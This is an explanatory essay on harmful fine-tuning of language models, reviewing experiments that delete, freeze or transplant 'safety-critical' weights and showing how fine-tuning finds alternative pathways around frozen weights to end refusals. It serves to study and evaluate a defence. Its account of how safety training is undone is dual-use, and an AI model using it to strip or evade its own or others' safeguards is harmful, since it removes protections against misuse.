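# Why freezing safety-critical weights does not stop harmful fine-tuning

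## What it means to locate safety in a model and to freeze it

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers can find small groups of weights whose removal makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. One proposed way to preserve a model's safety training is to freeze these weights, which means keeping them unchanged during further training, in the hope that the model will still refuse. In several experiments the models stopped refusing anyway, because training changed other weights.

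### How a model learns to refuse, and how it forgets

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This stage does not train them to follow instructions or to decline them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names two common methods for adding that training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards those they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists beside RLHF as typical practice, trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly. A model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests after this training is called an aligned model. All three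 methods adjust the same weights that the model uses for everything else, and none builds a separate refusal component.

Fine-tuning is more training, usually on a small dataset, to fit the model to a task. Qi and colleagues write it as a search for an update Δθ to the aligned model's weights θ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ the standing instructions that precede it, aᵢ the desired answer, and p the probability that the model gives to that answer. No term in the sum rewards the model for keeping its old behaviour. If refusal survives, it survives because the data did not push hard enough against it.

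Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough to undo much of a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got the top score. After training on ten harmful examples, 88.8% did. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and to 80.3% after fifty. Later models are no more resistant. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six of them on 100 harmful examples, and explicit refusals fell from above 90% of answers to 6% or less.

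Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers with the top harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, ran similar tests on newer models with 1,000 random examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 3.5% harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to 18.5% after Alpaca and 51% after Dolly. But for the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a different test set, Alpaca lowered the share from 8.6% to 6.6%. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakened safety substantially, though less than harmful data did. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations, ordinary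 forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, without deciding between them.

Harmful fine-tuning includes both deliberate attacks and accidents, such as when a customer weakens a model's safety while training it to be a better maths tutor. A protection that fails against attackers could still be worth having for such customers.

### Refusal rate, unsafe rate, attack success rate

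The refusal rate is the share of answers that explicitly refuse, which researchers usually find by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "sorry". The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a safety classifier calls harmful. The classifier is a second model trained to label text, often Meta's Llama Guard 3. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model does not refuse, as in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Other papers use "attack success rate" to mean the unsafe rate. Li and colleagues do this, so their percentages above are unsafe rates as defined here.

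| Answer to a harmful request | Explicit refusal? | Unsafe? | Attack success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | yes | no | no |
| Moral comment with no refusal phrase | no | no | yes |
| Usable harmful answer | no | yes | yes |
| Apology, then harmful content | yes | yes | no |

The second row is the usual source of trouble. Lee and colleagues compared phrase matching with the Llama Guard classifier on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, and the two disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of these disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. For example, when asked for help with harassing people online, one fine-tuned model replied that it is best to be respectful. Phrase matching does not count this reply as a refusal, even though it gives no help with harassment. A refusal rate of zero therefore does not mean that every answer is harmful.

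Classifiers also disagree with one another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight evaluators on identical answers. On the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one classifier found 1.9% successful attacks, another found 7.7%, and a human labeller found 5.0%. The first classifier's figure was low mostly because it missed misinformation, and the second's was high largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The cutoff also matters when a judge model scores harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Qi and colleagues used the stricter cutoff, so a looser one could only have raised their figures.

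Some measures can move in the wrong direction. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) warns about its own keyword score, which gives 30 points to a polite refusal containing the words "harmful" and "illegal" and none to a dangerous answer without such words. This score can therefore fall after a successful attack. Llama Guard 3 does much better. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that it agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five errors counted a safe answer as a successful attack, so unsafe rates from this classifier are probably a little high.

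Comparisons within one paper that use the same evaluator are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across papers. A high refusal rate also does not show that a model works well, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. Lee and colleagues guard against this by also counting refusals of harmless questions.

### Weights, layers, LoRA updates and subspaces

A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called its hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7b-Chat. The model repeatedly multiplies this list by matrices. A weight is one entry in such a matrix and sets how strongly one number in the incoming list contributes to one number in the outgoing list.

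A layer is a block of these matrices, and the text passes through the layers in order, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues write out what layer l does to a state r:

r(l+1) = F(A(r(l)) + r(l)) + A(r(l)) + r(l)

Here A is the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and F is the feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The layer adds its results to the incoming state and passes the sum on. A later layer can therefore add something that cancels what an earlier layer added.

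LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources than training all the weights. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million, a ratio of 1 to 256. LoRA changes the model's behaviour even though the original weights stay fixed, so freezing a layer here means giving it no addition.

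A direction is a pattern spread over the whole list of numbers, and a subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some chosen directions. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one, then UUᵀW is the part of W whose output lies in the subspace they span, and W − UUᵀW is the rest. A constraint on a subspace can allow every weight to change while ruling out certain joint changes.

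Localization means tying a behaviour to some of these parts, and researchers test for it in different ways. Wei and colleagues set weights to zero, and removing under 3% of them raised the attack success rate of Llama 2 chat models from 0 to over 90% while leaving general ability mostly intact. Li and colleagues scale each layer's weights up and down by 10 or 20% and count how many refusals appear or vanish. In Llama 3, this method singles out layer 13. Lee and colleagues copy hidden states from the original model into the damaged one and look for the depth at which refusal returns. Each experiment therefore uses a different criterion for "safety-critical", and a weight that meets one may not meet another.

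### The masked step

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the training program computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew. It then moves each weight a little the other way. Freezing puts a mask into this step:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (1 − mask) × gradient

The mask is 1 for a frozen weight and 0 for a free one, and the multiplication by the mask runs weight by weight. Take two weights, 0.50 and 0.20, with gradients 2 and −1 and a learning rate of 0.01. Without a mask they become 0.48 and 0.21. With the first one frozen they become 0.50 and 0.21. (Some training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step whatever the gradient, and a proper freeze has to switch that off for the frozen ones.)

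With the mask, fine-tuning still minimizes the same loss on the same examples, but it can change fewer weights. The mask also doesn't control the signals passing through a frozen weight, because its input may come from unfrozen layers below and its output may go to unfrozen layers above. For a given text, the hidden states up to some depth stay exactly the same only if every layer from the bottom to that depth is frozen.

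### Who can enforce a freeze

The mask that freezes weights is part of the training code, so it constrains only people who cannot edit that code. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes two situations. In the first, a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads data, and the provider runs the training without handing over the weights. The provider can freeze any weights it likes, although the customer still chooses the data and may do so with the freeze in mind. In the second, someone has downloaded the weights and can change anything, including the mask. Nothing in the weights themselves enforces the freeze, so the next training run can update all of them.

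OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanies models whose weights the company released, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models past their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. OpenAI is also winding down its own fine-tuning platform, at least for self-serve customers, and has closed it to new users, according to a May 2026 update to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Existing active customers can start training jobs through January 6, 2027, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum.

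Enforcing a freeze matters less when the people fine-tuning the model mean no harm. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records can freeze weights to protect itself, and has no reason to unfreeze them. Both the hospital and the provider need to know whether the model stays safe when the freeze is left in place.

### The inference under test

The case for freezing runs in three steps:

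1. Removing these weights ends refusal.
2. So refusal depends on these weights.
3. So keeping these weights fixed keeps refusal.

The move from the first step to the second is reasonable, provided the removal did not simply wreck the model. The third step does not follow, as a toy model with two weights shows. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score w₁h + w₂ is above zero, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, a harmful request scores 1 and the model refuses it, while a harmless one scores −1 and the model answers it. Setting w₁ to zero lowers the harmful request's score to −1, so the model no longer refuses it, and w₁ counts as safety-critical by the removal test. But if we freeze w₁ at its original value of 2 and training lowers w₂ to −3, the harmful request again scores −1 and the model answers it, even though w₁ has not changed.

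The removal experiment changes only the critical weights, so its result cannot settle what happens when fine-tuning under a freeze changes only the other weights. The third step needs a further premise, that no change to the unfrozen weights can end refusal. An alternative pathway is a change to the unfrozen weights alone that does end refusal.

It is hard to believe that a model with billions of free weights has no alternative pathway to harmful behavior. But a freeze can still work in practice if fine-tuning never reaches such a pathway, and a short run on mostly harmless data may stop well before it does. How much fine-tuning a freeze can withstand depends on the model, the data and the part that is frozen, and only experiments can settle it. In the first of these experiments, Wei and colleagues found that freezing resisted only small amounts of fine-tuning.

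## Freezing individual weights in Llama 2

Wei and colleagues published the first direct test of freezing at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They used the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Those models are old now, but the design of the experiment is still useful. The researchers scored every weight for its importance to refusal, deleted high-scoring weights to check the scores, then froze high-scoring weights and fine-tuned the rest.

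### Scoring each weight

The score needs examples of refusal. Wei and colleagues took 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, gave them to Llama2-7B-chat and collected answers that declined. For an example x, made of a prompt and a response, the model's error is

L(x) = −log p(response | prompt)

This is the quantity that fine-tuning minimises, applied here to refusals. The score of the weight in row i and column j of a matrix W is then

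I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over x of | Wᵢⱼ × ∂L(x)/∂Wᵢⱼ |

This is the SNIP score, which comes from research on shrinking neural networks by deleting weights. Multiplying the gradient ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ by the weight estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 scores 1.0, and a weight of 0.20 with a gradient of −1 scores 0.2. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly and considers one weight at a time, so it can be very inaccurate when thousands of weights are deleted at once. Because the score is an absolute value, a weight can also score high when deleting it would make refusals more likely.

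Wei and colleagues call each of these entries a "neuron", a word that usually means a whole unit of the network, with thousands of weights. Their "safety-critical neurons" are individual weights scattered through the matrices.

A high safety score alone turned out to be a poor guide to what is special about refusal. Deleting the top-scoring weights did end refusal, but it also cut the model's average accuracy on six standard tests of reading, common sense and school science from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model that can barely write a sentence cannot refuse properly either. So Wei and colleagues computed a second score on ordinary instructions and answers, the utility score, and subtracted one set from the other:

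S(p, q) = (top q% by safety score) − (top p% by utility score)

The method ranks weights separately within each row of each matrix. With p and q both at 5, 2.41% of the weights remain in the set. This means about half of the top 5% for safety are also in the top 5% for utility, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Refusing a harmful request requires understanding it, so one would expect a large overlap.

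### Deleting the isolated weights

Setting that 2.41% to zero raised the attack success rate of Llama2-7B-chat from 0 to 0.92 on 100 AdvBench prompts not used in the scoring. Accuracy on the six tests fell from 0.58 to 0.51, so the model lost some ability but still worked. In the larger Llama2-13B-chat, deleting 1.72% gave an attack success rate of 0.96. Deleting less than 1% in the 7B model gave rates of only 0.06 to 0.21.

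Wei and colleagues also removed directions instead of single weights. They collected the outputs of each matrix on refusals and on ordinary answers, and used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions that carry most of a set of outputs. If Πˢ projects onto the main directions for refusals and Πᵘ onto those for ordinary answers, the part they removed is

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

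where I is the identity matrix, so that I − Πᵘ strips out whatever the ordinary answers need. With six refusal directions and 96 ordinary ones, out of 4,096, removal gave an attack success rate of 0.71 and left accuracy at 0.58. This did less damage to general ability than deleting single weights, though it also removed less of the refusal.

Both results support the claim that refusal in Llama 2 depends on a small part of the model. But Wei and colleagues tried freezing only individual weights, because they saw no easy way to freeze directions with these projections. A direction combines many weights, and a mask that acts on individual weights cannot keep the combination fixed while those weights change.

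### The freezing test

Wei and colleagues froze the top q% of weights by safety score. They did not subtract the weights that matter for utility, as they had when choosing which weights to delete. They do not specify whether they used the SNIP score or the Wanda score, which multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. If they used SNIP scores computed on the same refusals, even the smallest freeze covered all of the 2.41% of weights whose deletion had ended refusal.

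They then fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. The attack success rates were:

| Weights frozen: | none | 9.61% | 19.22% | 28.83% | 48.05% | 67.27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 examples | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 examples | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

(The odd percentages are 96.1% of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70. Probably the ranking covered only the matrices inside the layers, which hold about 96% of the model's weights, while the percentages count the whole model.)

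The original model had an attack success rate of 0, so the share of the attack that a freeze prevented is the drop in the rate divided by the rate without a freeze. The largest freeze prevented (0.53 − 0.23) / 0.53, or about 57%, of the attack at 10 examples, 7% at 50, and 5% at 100. Freezing 48% of the weights prevented 36% of the attack at 10 examples and none at 50 or 100.

Without a freeze, 10 harmless examples bring the rate to 0.53. With two-thirds of the weights frozen, the rate is 0.23 after 10 examples and 0.85 after 50, so reaching 0.53 takes fewer than 40 extra examples.

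Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a difference of 0.01 is a single answer, and a rate near 0.5 has a sampling error of about 0.05. The gap between 0.53 and 0.52 is therefore noise, and the gap between 0.94 and 0.89 may be too. The drop from 0.53 to 0.23 is far too large for the choice of prompts to explain, but it could depend on which 10 examples were used for training. Wei and colleagues repeated one of their deletion experiments with several random seeds but report no repeats for freezing.

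They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, whether or not it was harmful. This matters more than usual here because Alpaca contains few refusals, so training on it could teach a model to stop using those phrases before it starts giving harmful answers.

The more serious gap is the lack of a random freeze, which neither the main text nor the appendix reports. In a short training step with plain gradient descent, the error on the training data falls by roughly

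learning rate × sum of squared gradients over the free weights

Freezing two-thirds of the weights at random would cut this sum to about a third on average. The model would learn everything more slowly, including whatever in Alpaca weakens refusal. The 57% at 10 examples might therefore come from protecting the right weights or just from training fewer of them. The freezing table gives only attack success rates, so readers cannot check whether the frozen models also learned less from Alpaca. The paper does include a random baseline for deletion. Removing 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5, while removing the 10% with the lowest safety scores left it above 0.5. This is good evidence that the scores carry information, but it does not show whether freezing weights by score works better than freezing them at random.

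The failure at 50 and 100 examples is clear without such a control, because whatever effect the freeze had at 10 examples was almost gone by 50. These examples were harmless, which made them a milder test than a deliberate attack with harmful ones. Wei and colleagues did not test the freeze against harmful examples, and they tried it on only one model. Li and colleagues later repeated the freeze.

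### Why freezing most of the weights protects so little

The scores themselves may be part of the explanation. Both SNIP and Wanda multiply by the size of the weight, which makes sense for deletion because deleting a weight close to zero changes very little. But fine-tuning moves weights rather than setting them to zero, and in the basic training step, how far a weight moves depends on the gradient, not on the weight's size.

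Suppose one weight is 0.50 with a gradient of 0.4 on the refusal data, and another is 0.01 with a gradient of 2. Their SNIP scores are 0.20 and 0.02, so the freeze takes the first weight before the second. If fine-tuning then moved each weight by 0.05, the error on refusals would change by about 0.02 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The weight left free has five times as much influence over refusal per unit of movement. A ranking designed for deletion cannot identify such weights, though the paper does not show how common they are in Llama 2.

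It also matters where the frozen weights are. Each row of a matrix produces one number, the sum of its weights times the incoming numbers. Wei and colleagues define the ranking within each row, so freezing the top 70% still leaves about 1,229 free weights in a row of 4,096. For a single input, one free weight can set the row's output to any value, provided its incoming number isn't zero. With 1,229 free weights, training could in principle choose the row's output separately for up to 1,229 inputs, as long as the parts of those inputs that are multiplied by free weights are linearly independent. Every row of every matrix keeps some free weights, roughly 2.2 billion across the model. LoRA fine-tuning often works with less than a hundredth as many trainable weights.

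Weights with low safety scores also have some effect on refusal. When Wei and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring weights from Llama2-7B-chat, the model became slightly more resistant to an attack that samples several answers and succeeds if any is harmful. Some of those weights were apparently already making refusal less likely, and they can still grow during fine-tuning when only the highest-scoring weights are frozen.

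### Where the idea of an alternative pathway came from

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the model that bypass its safety mechanisms. They credit the hypothesis to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. That paper contains something related but not quite this hypothesis, and it includes no fine-tuning attack.

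Lee, Bai and colleagues studied toxic language, such as insults and obscenities, in GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019 with no training in refusal. They write the output of a layer's feed-forward part as a sum over its units:

output = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the hidden state, kᵢ is the unit's key, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and vᵢ is the vector that the unit adds to the hidden state. The better x matches the key, the more of vᵢ the unit adds. Some of these vectors make toxic words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the final hidden state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

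Next they trained the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic text, and the score fell to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the hidden state, so it matched the keys of the toxic units less closely. In their account, DPO had bypassed the toxic units without removing them. To check this, they strengthened the keys of seven toxic units in the trained model, and the score rose to 0.458.

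Lee, Bai and colleagues found that safety training bypassed the weights that produce toxic text, whereas Wei and colleagues propose that fine-tuning bypasses the weights that produce refusals. The analogy is reasonable, because if small changes elsewhere can bypass one set of weights, they can probably bypass another. But it may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning. DPO penalises the model for straying from its starting point, and Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that this penalty is why the changes were so small and so widely spread. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty and might make larger, more concentrated changes.

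Their experiment also suggests a different explanation of how safety training is undone. Strengthening the seven keys reopened the old route to toxic text, which DPO had left in place, rather than building a new one. Harmful fine-tuning of Llama 2 might likewise restore the model's tendency, from before its safety training, to answer every request. Wei and colleagues' table is equally consistent with fine-tuning building a new route or reopening an old one. In both cases, the freeze fails because changing the unfrozen weights is enough to end refusal.

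The bypass through earlier layers may not be general. The conference version of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* adds Llama 2, the model family that Wei and colleagues used, and the bypass did not appear in it. DPO instead turned the toxic units down through their gates, which are extra factors that scale each unit's contribution. The toxicity score fell from 0.359 to 0.138. Turning eight gates back on raised it only to 0.217, reversing a little over a third of the drop.

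In a follow-up co-authored by Andrew Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before DPO and set their 256 most toxic units to the average activations those units had after DPO. This achieved 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT2-medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so quieting these units explains only part of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the other units. A little over half of all units moved the model away from toxicity, while the others moved it towards toxicity.

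Toxicity in these models is a different behaviour from refusal in a chat model, so the percentages do not transfer. But the result shows that the units most closely tied to a behaviour can account for very little of how training changes it, so freezing only those units can leave most of the change free to happen. Wei and colleagues' experiment does not establish whether this happened in Llama 2, because they measured the fine-tuned models' answers but did not trace which changes to the unfrozen weights had ended refusal. Later researchers looked for those changes.

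## Which weights change when the important ones are frozen

Fine-tuning can lower its loss by changing any unfrozen weight with a nonzero gradient, whether or not that weight mattered for refusal beforehand. Freezing the important weights therefore stops harmful fine-tuning only if it leaves the other weights with almost no gradient.

### One training step under a freeze

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss for weight i. If every weight changes by a small amount Δᵢ, the loss changes by about Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ. Plain gradient descent sets Δᵢ = −ηgᵢ for a free weight, where η is the learning rate, and Δᵢ = 0 for a frozen one. Substituting these gives

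change in loss ≈ −η × (sum of gᵢ² over the free weights)

Every term in the sum is a square, so every unfrozen weight with a nonzero gradient helps lower the loss. Freezing weights removes their terms from the sum, which stops training only if the remaining terms add up to almost nothing.

If the frozen weights hold a share s of the sum of squared gradients, each step makes 1 − s of the progress it would have made without freezing. If the gradients keep their sizes, training then takes 1/(1 − s) times as many steps, which is twice as many for s = 0.5 and ten times as many for s = 0.9. A high share is hard to reach. If the gradients followed a normal distribution around zero, the 20% of weights with the largest gradients would hold about 65% of the sum, and freezing them would make training take not quite three times as long. Real gradients are probably more concentrated than that, which would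 make freezing more effective. Adam, a popular training method, gives all weights steps of roughly similar size, so the fall in the loss depends on the sum of absolute gradients instead of squares, but the conclusion is the same.

A toy example with invented numbers makes the delay visible. A model refuses harmful requests as long as its refusal score r = w₁ + w₂ is above zero, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1. Removing w₁ takes the score from 2.1 to 0.1 and nearly ends refusal, while removing w₂ only takes it to 2.0. The importance score from the freezing experiment on Llama 2, weight times gradient, is 20 times larger for w₁. But both weights have a gradient of 1, because r falls by the same amount whichever of them falls. If harmful fine-tuning simply minimises r with a learning rate of 0.1, this happens:

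| | No freeze | w₁ frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in r per step | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| r after 10 steps | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Steps until r is zero or below | 11 | 21 |
| w₁ and w₂ at that point | 0.9 and −1.0 | 2.0 and −2.0 |

Freezing the weight that carried 95% of the refusal score delays the loss of refusal by ten steps but does not prevent it. The delay can still be useful. If training stops after 15 steps, the model with the freeze has a score of 0.6 and still refuses, while the model without it stopped refusing four steps earlier. Wei and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their largest freeze prevented more than half of the attack after 10 examples but very little after 50.

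The first-order argument shows why a freeze can fail, but it is not enough to predict whether one will fail in a particular model. The derivation covers only a single step, and a real network is more complicated than a sum of two weights. Gradients change as the weights move, and changing the free weights may eventually stop lowering the score. For example, if w₂ could not fall below −1, the score would stop at 1 and the model would keep refusing however long the training lasted. The loss can also fall while the model still refuses, because part of the loss comes from the length, tone and format of the training answers.

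Limiting the total distance the weights may move has a similar weakness, because many tiny changes can add up to a large effect within a small distance. In a larger version of the toy model with n free weights, each with a gradient of 1, lowering r by 2.1 requires a total distance of 2.1/√n, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. That is about 1.5 for two weights and 0.0021 for a million. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes a stress test in which a language model was trained on harmful data under a strict limit on the distance from its aligned weights. The harmfulness score surged between steps 60 and 600 while the distance stayed stable. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that many settings of the weights satisfy the limit and some of them are harmful. The test shows at least that harmful settings existed within that distance. A tighter limit might exclude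 them, but it would also leave less room for useful learning.

### Scoring a weight by how far it moved

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2025) looked for the other weights that fine-tuning changes when the safety-critical ones are frozen. Their paper, *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, used Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They reached this question by studying fine-tuning across languages. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples in one language made both models unsafe in others as well. After training in English, Qwen-2's unsafe rate rose from 0.0% to 50.8% in English, from 0.0% to 48.6% in Chinese and from 3.4% to 42.5% in Arabic. An answer counted as unsafe only if two judge models, Llama Guard 3 and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, both classified it as harmful. This rule tends to understate the rates, but it avoids the problems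 with counting refusal phrases.

Poppi and colleagues suspected that an attack in any language changes the same safety-related weights. To find them they defined a score called Safety Information Localization, or SIL:

SIL(wᵢ) = average over x of | (wᵢ after fine-tuning − wᵢ before) × ∂L(x)/∂wᵢ |

Here x is a harmful request with an answer that complies, and L(x) is the aligned model's error on that answer. Sixteen such examples, none from the fine-tuning data, were enough for the scoring. The product estimates how much one weight's movement changed the model's error on harmful answers.

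The SNIP score that Wei and colleagues used is the special case in which the weight moves to zero. SIL uses the weight's actual movement instead, so a weight does not score highly merely because it is large.

Computing SIL requires a model that has already lost its refusals. A provider who wanted to freeze the high-scoring weights would first have to attack its own model, and the scores would be specific to that attack. A weight essential to refusal could still score zero because fine-tuning didn't move it. SIL is better understood as locating the harmful part of an update, although Poppi and colleagues call the selected weights safety-related parameters.

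### Copying the changes into the aligned model

A high score is only an estimate, so Poppi and colleagues tested it by transplanting weights. They started from the aligned model and gave the selected weights their fine-tuned values:

new model = (1 − γ) × aligned weights + γ × fine-tuned weights

The mask γ is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other. For example, if fine-tuning changes two of the aligned model's weights from 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.48 and 0.21, and only the first is selected, the new model has 0.48 and 0.20.

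Copying the 20% of weights with the highest SIL scores brought the unsafe rate close to that of the fully fine-tuned model. When the team selected weights by SNIP or by how far they had moved, they had to copy more of them for the same effect. English scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed little after the transplant, going from 67.3 to 69.3 for Qwen-2 and from 66.3 to 65.8 for Llama. Qwen-2's Bengali score fell from 50.5 to 42.0, but full fine-tuning caused the same loss.

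The copied changes still raise the unsafe rate when the rest of the aligned model has been altered. Poppi and colleagues took a version of Llama-3.1 that other developers had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions and copied in changes they had located in the original Llama. The unsafe rate rose from 0.9% to 25.7% in English and from 2.9% to 19.4% in Turkish.

For the freezing experiment they narrowed the selection. They scored the weights of the English-trained model separately with harmful examples in five languages, took the top 20% for each language, and kept only the weights that appeared in all five lists. Call these weights the original set. They froze the original set in the aligned model, repeated the same English fine-tuning, and ran the whole scoring procedure again on the result. The weights it selected this time form the replacement set. Finally they copied each set, with its fine-tuned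 values, into an otherwise unchanged aligned model. The unsafe rates in English were:

| | Qwen-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Fully fine-tuned, no freeze | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Aligned model with the original set copied in | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Aligned model with the replacement set copied in | 30.5% | 37.7% |

Most of the percentages in the paper's results correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 315, the size of one of its test sets. If they were measured on that set, 31.7% and 30.5% represent 100 and 96 harmful answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

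Results vary more in the other four test languages, Italian, Chinese, Bengali and Arabic. On Llama, for instance, the replacement set scored higher than the original in Bengali (34.9% against 27.0%) but slightly lower in Arabic (22.4% against 24.4%). Averaged over all five languages, the original set was more harmful on Qwen-2 (25.6% against 23.6%), and the replacement set was more harmful on Llama (33.4% against 30.9%).

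### Zero overlap was guaranteed

The original and replacement sets have no weights in common, and copying the replacement set into the aligned model makes it unsafe. Poppi and colleagues take these results as confirmation that fine-tuning finds alternative pathways.

The absence of overlap is not evidence, because it follows from the definition of the score. A frozen weight doesn't change, so its SIL score is zero. In the toy model, both weights score 1.1 after the unfrozen run. After the run with w₁ frozen, w₁ scores 0 and w₂ scores 2.1. Freezing the top-scoring weights always produces a new list without them, provided enough other weights have moved. The overlap would have been zero even if the freeze had worked and the model had kept refusing.

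When some of the changes to the free weights were copied into the aligned model, more than a third of Llama's answers in English became harmful, although every weight in the original set still had its aligned value. If changes to the free weights could not end refusal, the model should have stayed safe. The result directly demonstrates an alternative pathway, using a stricter measure of harm than Wei and colleagues had used.

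The two sets differ in size, especially on Qwen-2, which complicates the comparison between them. Only 45.8% of the weights in Qwen-2's top 20% appeared in all five language lists, so the original set, and therefore the freeze, covered only about 9% of the model's weights. After the freeze, the five lists agreed on 99.9% of their entries, so the replacement set that did the same damage contained about 20% of the weights, more than twice as many as the original.

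The narrow freeze also left more than half of Qwen-2's top-scoring weights for English free to change, and some of these may be in the replacement set. Zero overlap between the replacement set and the original set doesn't rule this out, because these weights were never in the original set. The Qwen-2 result therefore shows that training could get around a freeze of 9% of the weights, but not that it could get around a freeze of the 20% that mattered most in English.

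The test is fairer for Llama because the two sets are nearly equal in size. Its five lists shared 97.9% of their entries before the freeze, so the original set held about 19.6% of the weights and the replacement set about 20.0%. The unsafe rates were 38.1% and 37.7%.

Even the Llama result contains a discrepancy that Poppi and colleagues do not explain. They report that copying the top 20% comes close to the effect of full fine-tuning, which was 60.0% in English. Yet copying the original set, which is nearly all of that 20%, produced only 38.1%. Either the missing 2.1% of the list matters far more than its size suggests, or the two measurements used different test prompts or lists.

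They also don't report the unsafe rate of the model they fine-tuned with the freeze in place, which is the number a provider would most want. The replacement set is only part of what changed in that run, so its 37.7% probably understates the damage. But without the full figure, we can't tell how much the freeze helped, if at all.

The team also reports no control with randomly chosen weights. In the unfrozen attack, they did try copying weights selected with harmless instructions instead of harmful ones, and the models stayed safe. This is good evidence that the choice of weights mattered there, but they report no such control for the run with the freeze. The existence of an alternative pathway isn't in doubt as a result, since that run changed only free weights. But without these controls, we can't tell whether the pathway depends on a particular 20% of the weights or whether a random 20%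 of the same changes would have worked nearly as well.

### New pathway or existing one

The copying test does not show whether the pathway was new, as Wei and colleagues had suggested, or already in use. In the toy model without a freeze, w₂ falls by 1.1 before refusal ends, compared with 2.1 when the freeze is applied. The same weight contributes in both runs, and the freeze only increases its contribution.

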